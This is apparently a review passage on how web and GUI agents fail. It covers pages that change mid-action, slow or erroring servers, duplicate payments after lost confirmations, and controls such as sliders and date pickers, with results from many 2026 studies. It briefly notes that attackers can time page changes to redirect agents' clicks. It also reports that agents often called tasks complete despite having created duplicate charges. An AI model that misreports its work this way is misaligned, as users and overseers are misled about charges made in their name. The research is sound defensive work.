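| Expiry | A one-time password or a CAPTCHA runs out of time | None | 10 of 10 |

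The three agents that coped with layout changes (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) all act on named elements, so their clicks still reach an item that a late-loading advert has pushed down the page. If the element has gone, the action usually fails with an error, which is better than clicking the wrong thing. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by screen coordinates, and it failed every layout case. For layout changes, how an agent acts therefore matters more than how it reads the page.

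Identifying elements by name doesn't help when the data changes. In the ticket case, the user wants a plane ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the harness captures it and $700 when the click arrives. The Buy button is still the same element with the same name, so the click works and the agent exceeds the user's limit. Similarly, when a login code expires, the password box and login button are still there, but the server no longer accepts the code. The agent can ask for a new one, but if it always takes longer to respond than a code lasts, it can retry forever.

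Jiang and colleagues timed the purpose-built pages to change while the agent was planning, so the 10-out-of-10 results show that these agents had no protection but give little indication of how often a user would be affected. Some of the real cases also apply a strict standard. In one, the agent must report Apple's current share price, and it fails if the quote has moved by the time it answers. Most users would probably accept a price that was a few seconds old, unless they were about to trade on it.

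Pop-ups that appear during a task cause other failures besides misplaced clicks. *D-GARA* (2025), a test of agents under everyday interruptions, found that success fell by more than 17.5% on average. The success rate of AgentCPM-GUI-8B, an agent trained specifically to operate interfaces, fell from 59.87% to 26.97%. These figures don't separate clicks that a pop-up intercepted from cases where the agent saw the pop-up and handled it badly. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

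### Four events, four failures

It is tempting to blame all of this on slow models. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, published in November, argue that the length of the delay doesn't reveal what went wrong. They track four events:

- **Environment change (E):** something relevant to the task changes on the page.
- **Observation (O):** a capture becomes available to the agent.
- **Commitment (D):** the agent's action becomes final.
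- **Receipt (A):** the application receives the action.

The type of failure depends on when the relevant change occurs in this sequence. A change after receipt does not harm the action. If the change comes between commitment and receipt, the action is *invalidated*, because it was right when the agent committed to it but wrong when it arrived. If the change comes before commitment, either the agent *missed* it because no capture showed it in time, or a newer capture showed it but the agent used an older one. Chen and Wang use *stale* only for this last case, although the word usually describes any action chosen from an outdated view. An action is *late* if it arrives after the opportunity to act has passed.

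Two runs of one of their tests show why the distinction matters. The agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. In both runs, 400 milliseconds passed between observation and receipt, and the click failed. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent committed to the click but before the click arrived, so the click was invalidated. In the other, it disappeared before the agent committed, but the latest capture still showed it, so the agent missed the change.

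Suppose that in both runs the agent spent 300 milliseconds deciding and the click took another 100 to arrive. If the notification vanished at 350 milliseconds, the agent had already decided to click, and only faster delivery could have made the click arrive in time. If it vanished at 250 milliseconds, a fresh capture in the last 50 milliseconds before the decision could have shown the agent that it was gone.

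The categories overlap. When a notification disappears, the agent also loses its chance to respond, so the invalidated click could also count as late. The sequence of events is more useful than the labels because it shows which step to fix.

### Stopping the clock

An agent may fail on a changing page because the page changed while it was thinking, or because it is bad at the task. Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a test bed with five small tasks, to separate these two explanations. The agent has to click a disappearing notification, click a moving balloon, type an authenticator code that expires, press a button that a late banner pushes down the page, or follow a trading signal that can reverse.

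Each task runs under three conditions. In Paused, the task freezes while the agent computes. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as it would on a live page, at the same times, but an answer that was right at the start is still accepted. In Live, the task continues while the agent computes, and the answer has to be right when it arrives. A drop in performance from Paused to Replay would mean that the changing screenshots confuse the agent. A drop from Replay to Live means that the agent could do the task but answered too late.

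One agent, which plans its action and locates the target in separate steps, succeeded in 96% of Replay trials and 29% of Live trials. Both conditions used the same changing pictures, so the pictures can't explain the lower success rate in Live trials.

An agent running Qwen3.8-27B gave starker results. It clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted only 4. It also dropped from 100% to 0% on the balloon and the trading signal, even though it answered before the deadline, because by then the balloon had moved away from the chosen point or the signal had switched from buy to sell.

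Chen and Wang then kept the timing fixed and changed only the screenshot that supplied the click's coordinates. With the balloon moving at 4, 8 or 16 pixels a second, clicks aimed at its original position always missed. Clicks aimed at its position in the last screenshot before the agent committed to the click always hit. The model took just as long in both cases, so the improvement came from the newer screenshot.

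### Checking the page just before acting

The simplest remedy is to check the page again before acting. In Jiang and colleagues' version, called pre-execution validation, the harness attaches two standard browser monitors when it captures the page. One records changes to the DOM, such as new elements, altered text or a button that becomes disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. After the model chooses an action, the harness inspects both records. If they are empty, it carries out the action. Otherwise it cancels the action and alerts the user.

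Jiang and colleagues added this check to one of their ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the fourteen cases ten times. The agent failed on all fourteen without the check, but never acted on a changed page with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Adding a warning about page updates to the agent's instructions had no measurable effect. This makes sense because even a cautious model still works from the old capture.

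A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action. When Jiang and colleagues timed changes to fall around that moment, 5 of 2,000 attempts succeeded. Closing the gap completely would require browser support. They suggest letting an agent submit an action with a precondition, so that the browser carries it out only if, for example, the target is still the same element in the same place.

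The perfect score counts only wrong actions avoided, so an agent that stopped whenever anything changed would also earn it. Stopping is the right outcome for the $700 ticket, but it leaves the task unfinished when a pop-up appears before the agent has opened the article or a code expires before the user has logged in.

Desktop programs have no DOM to monitor, so Xu's version compares screenshots. Just before each click, it takes a new screenshot and looks for changes around the target and elsewhere on the screen. It also checks the list of open windows for new alerts. Xu reports that this added less than 0.1 seconds and caused no unnecessary stops in 30 ordinary runs. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the check for OSWorld, it added 1.4 seconds per click. The check cannot detect a change that isn't visible, such as a button that looks the same but now submits the form somewhere else.

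Chrome already has a check of this kind. In the code of Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, the agent's controller validates each action against the page content it last observed and ends the action if the validation fails. For each tab, Chromium records that content and the positions of page elements. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across different devices, instead ties each action to a numbered revision of the page and rejects the action if it has recorded a newer one. This check misses any changes to the live page that Nexus hasn't recorded.

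An attacker could also time a page change to redirect an agent's click. Jiang et al. and Xu both show that this works on agents without such checks. The checks also help against these attacks, except when they cannot detect the change.

### Harmless changes

The main objection to checking before every action is that many pages never stop changing. Adverts refresh, counters tick and banners rotate, and a check that stops at every change will stop at these too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their monitors ignore purely cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Otherwise, the monitors test only the first half of the condition, whether the page has changed.

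Xu's check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels away from the target have changed. Su and colleagues tried it on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, and success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and from 34.7% to 32.0% with Qwen3.8-27B. With the larger model, success fell most on live dashboards, from 70.4% to 51.9%, as one would expect, because a refreshing panel easily changes more than 0.2% of those pixels.

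These numbers are noisy, though, and less convincing than the explanation. When Su and colleagues ran the unprotected approach a second time, in their own software, it also scored 33.3%, so a drop of six points could be chance. The dashboard figure is based on only nine tasks.

One way round the objection is to check only the values that matter. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a system in which the user approves a payment and the software then compares the approved payee and amount with the values actually leaving the browser. It ignores differences in spacing and capital letters and stops only if the payee or amount has changed, so a refreshed advert would not stop the payment. The same approach would suit a train booking, where the price, date and passenger are known in advance, but it is less useful for a click on a news page, which has no short list of values to compare.

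NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, uses a more general method. A second, very small model watches the screen continuously and answers fixed questions, such as whether the target has moved or a new dialog covers it. If a dialog, an error or a different page appears while the main model is still reasoning, NightWatch interrupts the main model and restarts its reasoning from the new screen. If the target has gone by the time the action is ready, NightWatch cancels the action. In one game, the agent had to click a cyan square among others that rotated. The squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click, so NightWatch cancelled it, and the next click was right.

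On the dynamic tasks, the target had changed in 15.9% of aimed actions, and cancelling outdated actions cut this to 3.6%. With the larger model, overall success was 44.2% with NightWatch and 39.5% without it. With the smaller model, it didn't change. Given the noise, the evidence that NightWatch prevents outdated clicks is stronger than the evidence that it helps agents complete more tasks. On OSWorld, it cancelled only 0.03 actions per task, and success was about the same with and without it.

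NightWatch saved time on OSWorld mainly by deciding when to take the next screenshot. Most harnesses pause for a fixed period after each action, which can waste time or capture a half-drawn page. Su and colleagues found that the screen took anything from a moment to more than 15 seconds to settle, with a median of 1.22 seconds. In 9.6% of steps, the standard agent acted on a screenshot taken while the screen was still changing. NightWatch reduced this to 2.6% and shortened the average task from 666 to 615 seconds, although the model that watches the screen needs its own graphics processor.

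*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) identifies a function in the browser agent Skyvern that performs an action and immediately reports it as completed without observing the page again. The model may then plan its next step as if the page had already responded.

### Revising the action instead of starting again

When a check finds a relevant change, the software can give the model a new screenshot and let it choose again, but this takes several more seconds, during which the page can change again. Chen and Wang propose keeping the decision and updating only the part that is out of date. If the agent has decided to click the balloon, the software finds the balloon in the latest screenshot and corrects the coordinates. If it has decided to type the authenticator code, the software substitutes the new code. Their system, Chronotope, does this just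 before committing the action, and asks the model again only if the decision itself no longer makes sense.

They compared the three responses over 100 trials each. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Task | Change | Keep the action | Ask the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | | | | |
| Balloon | Drifts at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon | Drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
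| Balloon | Drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon | Jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Named balloon among others | Drifts at 8 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Authenticator code | Changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Button | A banner pushes it down | 0 | – | 100 |
| **UI-TARS-1.5-7B** | | | | |
| Balloon | Drifts at 8 pixels a second | 0 | – | 69 |

When the balloon drifted at 2 pixels a second, the agent's original click was always close enough to hit it. If the harness asked the model again, the agent always missed, because the extra call gave the balloon time to drift away. At 1 pixel a second, asking again did no harm, probably because the harness asked only after the balloon had moved 6 pixels, and the agent had usually clicked by then.

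Updating an action took about a thousandth of a second. Asking the model again added up to 6.1 seconds, but it worked almost every time when the page changed once and then stayed put. A late advert or cookie banner behaves much more like the balloon that jumps than the one that drifts, so looking again and choosing again should be good enough on most websites, though slow.

Updating also works in fewer cases than the table suggests. Chen and Wang wrote a separate updating routine for each task, such as one that locates the balloon. An agent on an unfamiliar website would need a general method, and using another large model for this would bring back the delay. For layout changes, agents that act on named elements already have something close to a general method, because the harness looks up the element's position just before the agent acts.

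This kind of update doesn't help if the right action has changed. New coordinates for the Buy button are useless when the trading signal has switched from buy to sell, and the same is true for the ticket that now costs $700. In both cases the agent has to reconsider what to do, which takes time.

### When the agent is too slow

Preventing late actions requires a faster agent. Chronotope cut the typical response time by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, an existing agent system, using the same 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the reduction came from having the model write less, since Agent S3 spends much of its time producing written checks, descriptions and plans. With 1 second to respond, neither system succeeded. With 8 seconds, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. With 16 seconds, Agent S3 succeeded in 88% of trials.

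For shorter deadlines, an agent can prepare its responses in advance. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a prompt that appears briefly and asks for one of three keys. While the screen is quiet, the model writes rules for responding to each possible prompt. When the prompt appears, the same model only has to pick the matching rule, which takes a fraction of the usual time. With a window of 650 milliseconds, success rose from 21 to 33 trials out of 42 (50% to 79%), and the agent never pressed a wrong key.

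An agent that prepared a sequence of keys without watching for the prompt scored zero, as did one that predicted ahead but called the full model again at each step. The method needs about 2.4 seconds of quiet to prepare, and someone must be able to list the possible events beforehand. Such a list is often impossible on DynaCU-Bench, where the method did no better overall than an ordinary agent.

Reacting faster doesn't help an agent that never sees the change. Li and Shi note that a typical agent takes one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds and receives no audio, so a notification can appear and disappear between screenshots. Their method samples the screen about three times a second, transcribes any speech, and has the model write a short note on what is new. The notes stay in the model's record after the harness discards the images. On a page that rotated through five customer reviews, this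 let Claude Sonnet 4.6 count how many contained the word "excellent", although no single screenshot showed them all.

Li and Shi report gains of up to 48 percentage points on their 100 tasks. Su and colleagues tested the method on the 49 tasks that don't require sound, with the list of page elements removed, and found no gain. The method scored 37.4%, against 39.5% for the standard agent. Much of the original improvement may therefore come from sound and page text, although the two studies also used different models.

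The larger model still failed 21 of those 49 tasks in every run with NightWatch. On these tasks, the agent took an average of 9.1 seconds to generate each action, and most runs ran out of time. Starting again from a fresh screenshot doesn't help if the page changes again before the agent can respond.

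## What happens when a site is slow, returns an error or saves only part of the work?

An agent can also fail when the page has not changed since the agent captured it. The agent clicks in the right place, but the request is slow, the server refuses it, or the server completes it and the confirmation never arrives. The agent then has to wait, try again or stop. If it is buying a ticket, for example, the wrong choice can leave the user without a ticket or with a duplicate.

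### Reading a page too soon

In the mildest case, the agent captures a page before it has finished loading. The model may take an empty list of trains to mean that none are running, or mistake a slow reply for a failure and click again. In Yin and colleagues' tests, loops of repeated actions made up 25% of the text-based agents' classified failures on tasks that required patience, a higher share than for any other type of change.

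In *WaitLens*, Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how fixed waits between actions affect the agents that Meituan, a Chinese company, uses to test its phone apps. They replayed 3,868 recorded interactions and checked how often each waiting rule would have captured an unfinished screen.

| Wait after each action | Captured too early |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 71.8% |
| 2 seconds | 23.6% |
| 3 seconds | 13.2% |
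| 5 seconds | 8.0% |
| 10 seconds | 2.3% |
| 20 seconds (Meituan's setting) | 0.1% |
| WaitLens (2.2 seconds on average) | 15.6% |

Meituan's setting is safe but wastes time, because the screen was ready after about 2 seconds on average. WaitLens is a small model that predicts from recent screenshots whether loading has finished. On these recordings it was only slightly better than a fixed 3-second wait, although a fixed wait that suits one set of phones and networks may not suit another. Some of its errors would be hard to avoid using screenshots alone. In one case, a voucher's price changed after the page looked complete.

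A browser harness can use more than screenshots to judge whether a page is ready. *WEBSERV* (2025) delays the next observation until the page has had no outstanding network requests for a set period, such as half a second, and reports an error if that never happens. Vardanyan describes a tool that waits for particular text to appear or disappear, such as a success message or a loading notice. In *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026), simply adding waits to model-written web scripts cut timing failures from 25% to 5%.

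### Temporary errors and expired logins

A briefly overloaded server may return an error page, which most people would refresh. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested whether agents do the same. The test used a proxy, also called WAREX, that relays traffic between the agent's browser and the website. It decrypts each response, passes it on or alters it, and encrypts it again. The tester chooses the fault and a rule for when it occurs, such as on the first visit to an address, every third visit or a random one. The proxy works with existing benchmarks because neither the agent nor the website has to be changed.

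Kara and colleagues used 660 tasks from WebArena (self-hosted sites), 112 from REAL (replicas of well-known sites) and 643 from WebVoyager (live sites). They ran a different agent on each benchmark, all using the older GPT-4o. To simulate a network error, a proxy added a 10-second delay and showed an error page. To simulate a server error, it returned code 500, the general code for a server fault. The remedy was a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

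| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with instruction | Server error | Server error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

After server errors on WebArena, the agent mostly gave up, and its average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3. Server errors hurt the WebVoyager agent less, probably because its harness sends it to Google after an error.

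The instruction recovered roughly 40–50% of the loss on WebArena and nearly all of it on WebVoyager. The WebVoyager figures should be read with some caution, because the paper's text gives a gain of only 0.25% for server errors while its results table shows 11 points. On REAL, the changes amount to one or two tasks.

A third fault delayed the page's scripts by 10 seconds, so some buttons appeared but didn't work. This lowered success on WebArena and REAL but not on WebVoyager, where pages load so many scripts that delaying a few made little difference.

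Newer models seem much better at recovering from a failed request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and similar work. When a request timed out or returned an error without having run, the agents completed the task 99% of the time. However, they called the services directly rather than through web pages.

Refreshing the page doesn't always fix the problem. One test condition in *RealGUINoise* (2026) has a retry button that always leads back to the same failed page, so the agent has to recognise when to stop. If the user's login has expired, the server will keep refusing requests until someone logs in again, which may require a password or code that the agent doesn't have. After the new login, the agent has to check which earlier steps the server kept, because a half-completed form may be gone. There is little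 evidence on how well agents do this. Yin and colleagues built an expired-session fault, but none of their 519 tasks uses it.

### A payment with no confirmation

Trying again is riskier when the request was supposed to change something. Suppose the agent booking the train from York to Leeds presses "Pay £18", sees a spinner for a while and then an error message, and presses the button again. Whether it should press again depends on what the server did the first time.

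| Stored on the server | Right next step | Result of paying again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Submit again | One payment, one ticket |
| The payment and the booking | Stop and report the booking | Two payments, two tickets |
| The payment but no booking | Get the booking completed without a second payment | Two payments, one ticket |

The browser receives the outcome only in the server's reply, so if the reply is lost, it displays the same message in all three cases. Li checked that the models couldn't distinguish the outcomes either by running pairs of tests that differed only in whether the timed-out request had gone through. The model's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% when Li ran an identical test twice.

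Software that retries automatically therefore risks repeating an action that worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models with software that repeated a failed call up to three times. When the action had worked but the confirmation was lost, 53% of trials produced a duplicate. In Li's tests, adding automatic retries to the software layer below the model cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The retries had already created the duplicate by the time the model received word of a problem.

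In one of the faults Li tested, the server stores the first half of a batch of records and then times out. Sending the whole batch again duplicates the first half, so the agent should find out which records are missing and send only those. Across four models, 25% of these runs created duplicates.

### Checking before trying again

Before paying again, the agent can look for evidence elsewhere on the site, such as a list of the user's bookings. It needs a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the action worked. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, published in August, built this check into the software that carries out an agent's actions. "Non-atomic" means that an action may do something other than succeed or fail cleanly. They consider four cases:

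- **Timeout after dispatch:** the server receives the request and may complete it, but the reply doesn't arrive in time.
- **Delayed visibility:** the save succeeds, but a check straight afterwards returns the old data.
- **Partial success:** the server makes only some of the changes, and may still report success.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because someone else has changed the record since the agent read it.

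After an unclear reply from the site, the software waits briefly and checks the stored records. If they show the expected result, it reports success. If they show that the action didn't produce that result, it repeats the action, at most once. If the records are inconclusive, it checks them again later.

The check has to cover the contents of a record as well as its existence. For an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues require

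$$C = [\text{row exists}] \land [\text{invoice number matches}] \land [\text{amount matches}].$$

If the server created the row but failed to store the amount, a check for the row alone would pass. Similarly, a train booking may exist but have the wrong date or no passenger name. The agent should also count the bookings, since a check for a correct booking would still pass if there were a duplicate.

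Mansoor and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with Gemini Flash-Lite, running each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times. In the first task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the method raised success from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20%. In the second task, recording an invoice, it cut that share from 76% to 20%. Success was already 96% without the method, so a test of the final result alone would have missed most of the duplicates.

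These gains probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary agent, because the comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking. Two of the six reductions in duplicates also fell just short of statistical significance.

A separate experiment (an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see which ones matter) used the customer task at the medium fault level:

| Method | Success | Runs with duplicates |
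|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

The improvement came from checking, and retrying added nothing here. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. This result is weak evidence against retrying because the results vary a lot with the setup. In the main experiment, the full method succeeded in every run of the same task at the same fault level.

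Even without special software, the best recent models often check whether an action went through. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost in a timeout, the six strongest models Li tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs. It helped that the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across six models on the faults that a check can resolve, mostly because of the weaker models.

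### When the check comes too early

Checking whether a request went through can also mislead the agent. Many services keep several copies of their data, and the copy behind a list or search page may be minutes out of date. An agent that has already bought a ticket may open the list of bookings, find nothing and buy a second one. Li looked at runs in which the confirmation was lost and the agent checked before sending the request again. When the list was out of date, 13.4% of these runs produced duplicates, compared with 0.8% when it was up to date.

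A timeout is worse if the first request has yet to take effect. When a timed-out request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the six strongest models created duplicates in 56% of runs, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this unless there is a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time $T$ when its first request is lost, which requires sending the request again within that time. Now suppose the first request is merely late and takes effect after a delay $\delta$, while the list lags by $\lambda$. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, everything the agent can observe up to time $T$ is the same as if the request had been lost, so it sends the request again, and the first one later takes effect too.

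Waiting before checking works when the delay has a known limit. When every delay was 90 seconds and software enforced a two-minute wait before checking, everything happened exactly once in 99% of runs, compared with 43% for a one-minute wait. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait achieved this in only 84% of runs.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique reference sent with a request. The server acts on each key only once, so repeating the request with the same key is harmless. When Li let every service accept keys, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9% across four models. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

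Agents can also pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), the prompt included a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose the correct key. An agent working through a web page usually can't add a key, because the site's code sends the payment, so the protection depends on the site's developers.

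If there is no key, it may be best to ask someone. The strongest models in Li's study created fewer duplicates when a service had no list to check (13%) than when it had one (28–31%). With no list, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

### Provoking the faults and counting duplicates

A test can compare agents fairly only if it produces the same fault at the same point each time. Li attaches each fault to a particular request, such as the second charge in a billing task, so it occurs there for every model. Mansoor and colleagues generate a sequence of faults from a fixed random seed and reuse it for each method. Sah and colleagues, like Yin and colleagues, use paired tests. In Sah and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs without a fault. When the researchers repeated those successful runs with a fault, only 46.7% succeeded.

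A test that checks only the final state can easily miss duplicates. Li therefore logs every action the services carry out and counts a double charge even if the agent later refunds it. Kara and colleagues used the benchmarks' own scoring, which is mostly based on the agent's answer or the page it reached, so their results don't show whether any retry submitted something twice. The agent's report doesn't reliably reveal duplicates either. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced at least one duplicate.

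## Why do agents struggle with form controls that people find easy?

An agent can also fail when the page and server work properly, because it cannot operate the form's controls. Suppose the agent booking the train already knows the date, the stations and the price limit. It still has to enter these values on the page, and it may be unable to set a control that a person can set with one drag.

Many controls also display a new value before it takes effect. The user must first confirm it, for example by pressing Apply, Save or OK. An agent that skips this step may leave a screen that looks right although the actual value has not changed.

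### What each control demands

To use a date picker, an agent has to open a calendar, move to the right month, click the day and sometimes press OK. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a test from the automation company UiPath, includes 20 date-picker tasks. They cover single dates and date ranges, and some pickers accept typing while others need clicks. People who had never used the pages passed all 20. The agents sometimes clicked the right day number in the wrong month, or the blank space beside a date.

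A drop-down list may not put its options on the page until the agent clicks the box, types in it or just moves the focus to it, depending on the site. Some lists accept any text, but others, like the railway's station box, keep only an entry picked from the list.

A slider has no box to type in, so the agent has to work out how far to drag the handle to reach the right value. If a price slider covers £0 to £1,000 in 200 pixels, each pixel is worth £5, and an error of 10 pixels changes the price by £50.

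To filter a table, an agent usually has to make a choice for each column and then click Apply. If the page has several tables, each may have its own Apply button. To add formatting such as bold in a rich text box, the agent has to select exactly the right words and then click a toolbar button. A stray click in between clears the selection.

### Testing 97 controls separately

A long task can fail because of one date picker, but the final score doesn't show which control was at fault. *ComponentBench*, published by Guan, Lin and colleagues in August 2026, instead tests agents on short tasks that each focus on one control. It has 30 tasks for each of 97 types of control, 2,910 in all. Most use controls from three popular libraries, Ant Design, MUI and Mantine. Language models wrote the tasks and built the pages, and a person completed every task twice to check that it worked. The person averaged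 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds per task.

One page has three similar small tables, labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to show payments that are late and in euros, and then apply the filters. A program checks five things:

- The agent changed the Invoices table.
- Its payment status filter is set to Late.
- Its currency filter is set to EUR.
- The Orders and Payouts tables are still unfiltered.
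- The agent committed the change with the Apply button belonging to Invoices.

An agent could choose both filters correctly and still fail by stopping before it clicks Apply. It could also apply the right filters to Payouts, which would leave the Invoices table unchanged and break an invariant. In a screenshot, either result might look close to what the user asked for.

When the page reaches the right state, a success banner appears and the run ends, so the agent doesn't have to judge when it has finished. This makes the pass rates a cleaner measure of how well agents handle controls, but they don't include the false completions that would occur in ordinary use.

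### Pointing or naming

Guan and colleagues tested six of their seven models in four ways. In three, the model always received a screenshot and chose its target by its entry in the accessibility tree, by a numbered label or by coordinates, depending on the setup. The fourth used Browser-Use, a separate agent framework that adds information from the DOM and allows up to four actions per turn. Every run was limited to 20 turns, so Browser-Use could take up to 80 actions and the others up to 20. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

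| Model | Accessibility tree | Numbered labels | Coordinates | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |

The seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, worked only by coordinates, in its own harness, and passed 12.6%.

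GPT-5 mini scored 83.1% with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with coordinates, on the same tasks and in the same harness. Its score fell by less than 5 points when numbered labels replaced the tree, and by another 30 when it also had to supply coordinates. So its main difficulty was probably pointing at the right place, although the labels also help by marking which parts of the page are controls.

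On a tidy page, GPT-5.4 did better with coordinates than with the tree or the labels, so a text description of the page isn't always an advantage. But with a medium amount of surrounding clutter, it passed 72.6% by coordinates and 82.3% with the tree. Across the models, the same clutter lowered the pass rate by 14.3 points for coordinate-based agents and by only 0.2 points for tree-based agents.

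High-resolution screens cause similar trouble. Cristescu and colleagues ran their simple tasks at three screen resolutions, and Claude Computer Use 4.0's score fell from 89.0% at 1024 by 768 pixels to 37.5% at 4K. The score of UiPath's own agent, using GPT-5, fell from 94.1% to 69.1%. These models date from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

How developers build a control matters too. *Affora* (Gao, 2026) compared 60 kinds of control in plain HTML with versions from eight component libraries. A mid-tier model passed 91% of the plain versions and between 68% and 87% of the library versions. Failures were common where options appeared only after a click, or where the page's code did not make clear what a control was or what it was set to. In one series of repairs, correcting the code's description of the controls raised success from 43% to 67%, and then exposing the available choices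 and current settings raised it to 90%. Changing the colours and layout made almost no difference as long as that information was intact. This is one researcher's work with small and mid-tier models, and the results for individual controls rest on three attempts each.

### Easy for people, hard for agents

The gap between people and agents is widest for controls that need dragging. Guan and colleagues group their 97 controls into 14 families, and the next table gives the six models' average pass rates for the five hardest families and the three easiest.

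| Family | Accessibility tree | Numbered labels | Coordinates | Browser-Use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging and workspaces | 72.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 | 29.7 | 47.7 |
| Sliders and other precise inputs | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 74.0 | 59.4 |
| Text and code editors | 67.8 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 83.6 | 61.9 |
| Dates and times | 76.2 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 83.4 | 71.2 |
| Expanding and scrolling sections | 76.0 | 64.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
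| Tick-boxes, switches and similar | 85.7 | 83.3 | 79.0 | 97.2 | 86.3 |
| Dialogs and pop-ups | 91.0 | 88.6 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| Buttons, links and tabs | 96.1 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 91.6 |

Browser-Use is the best option for editors but the worst for dragging. Its commands act on page elements, so they can't reproduce a real drag, such as moving a card between columns on a kanban board.

Nine of the 97 controls took the person two steps or fewer on average, yet agents passed them less than 60% of the time:

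| Control | Steps for a person | Agents' pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 1.7 | 24.4% |
| Divider between two panes | 1.3 | 38.3% |
| Slider with two handles | 1.9 | 39.9% |
| Adjustable meter | 1.6 | 46.5% |
| Transparency slider | 1.5 | 50.0% |
| Cards on a kanban board | 1.4 | 52.1% |
| Browser's standard drop-down list | 1.4 | 53.1% |
| Items moved between lists | 1.7 | 56.9% |
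| Items reordered within a list | 2 or fewer | 57.5% |

No control was hard for people but easy for agents. The controls that agents struggle with all involve dragging, except the drop-down list, which is probably hard for them because some screenshots don't show the open list.

A divider between panes is hard for agents because it is only a few pixels wide, it has to end up in an exact position, and some agents' view of the page doesn't list it as a control. Rich text editors were also among the hardest controls, at 40.7%, but people needed 4.9 steps to use them. Agents usually found the toolbar but couldn't keep the text selected. In editable tables, they often found the right row but failed to switch the cell into editing mode or confirm the change.

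### Letting go too early

In one failed slider task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter for "Server B" to 42%. It chose the right meter from the start and moved the bar, but the full range was only about 100 pixels wide. Its drags kept landing in the wrong place, its corrections shrank, and it ran out of turns with the meter at about 28%. The agent understood the instruction and could see the control, but it couldn't work out how far to drag.

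A person dragging a slider watches the value change and lets go when it is right. Many harnesses let the model drag only as a single action with a start and an end point, so the model sees the effect only after the mouse button is released. According to *ShowUI-π* (2025), earlier benchmarks had the same limitation because they recorded each drag as two points with only one screenshot.

Newer models have become very good at simple drag tasks. In *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 dragged a shape into its matching outline in all 150 trials. ComponentBench tested older models, so some of its drag-and-drop figures are probably too low for current agents.

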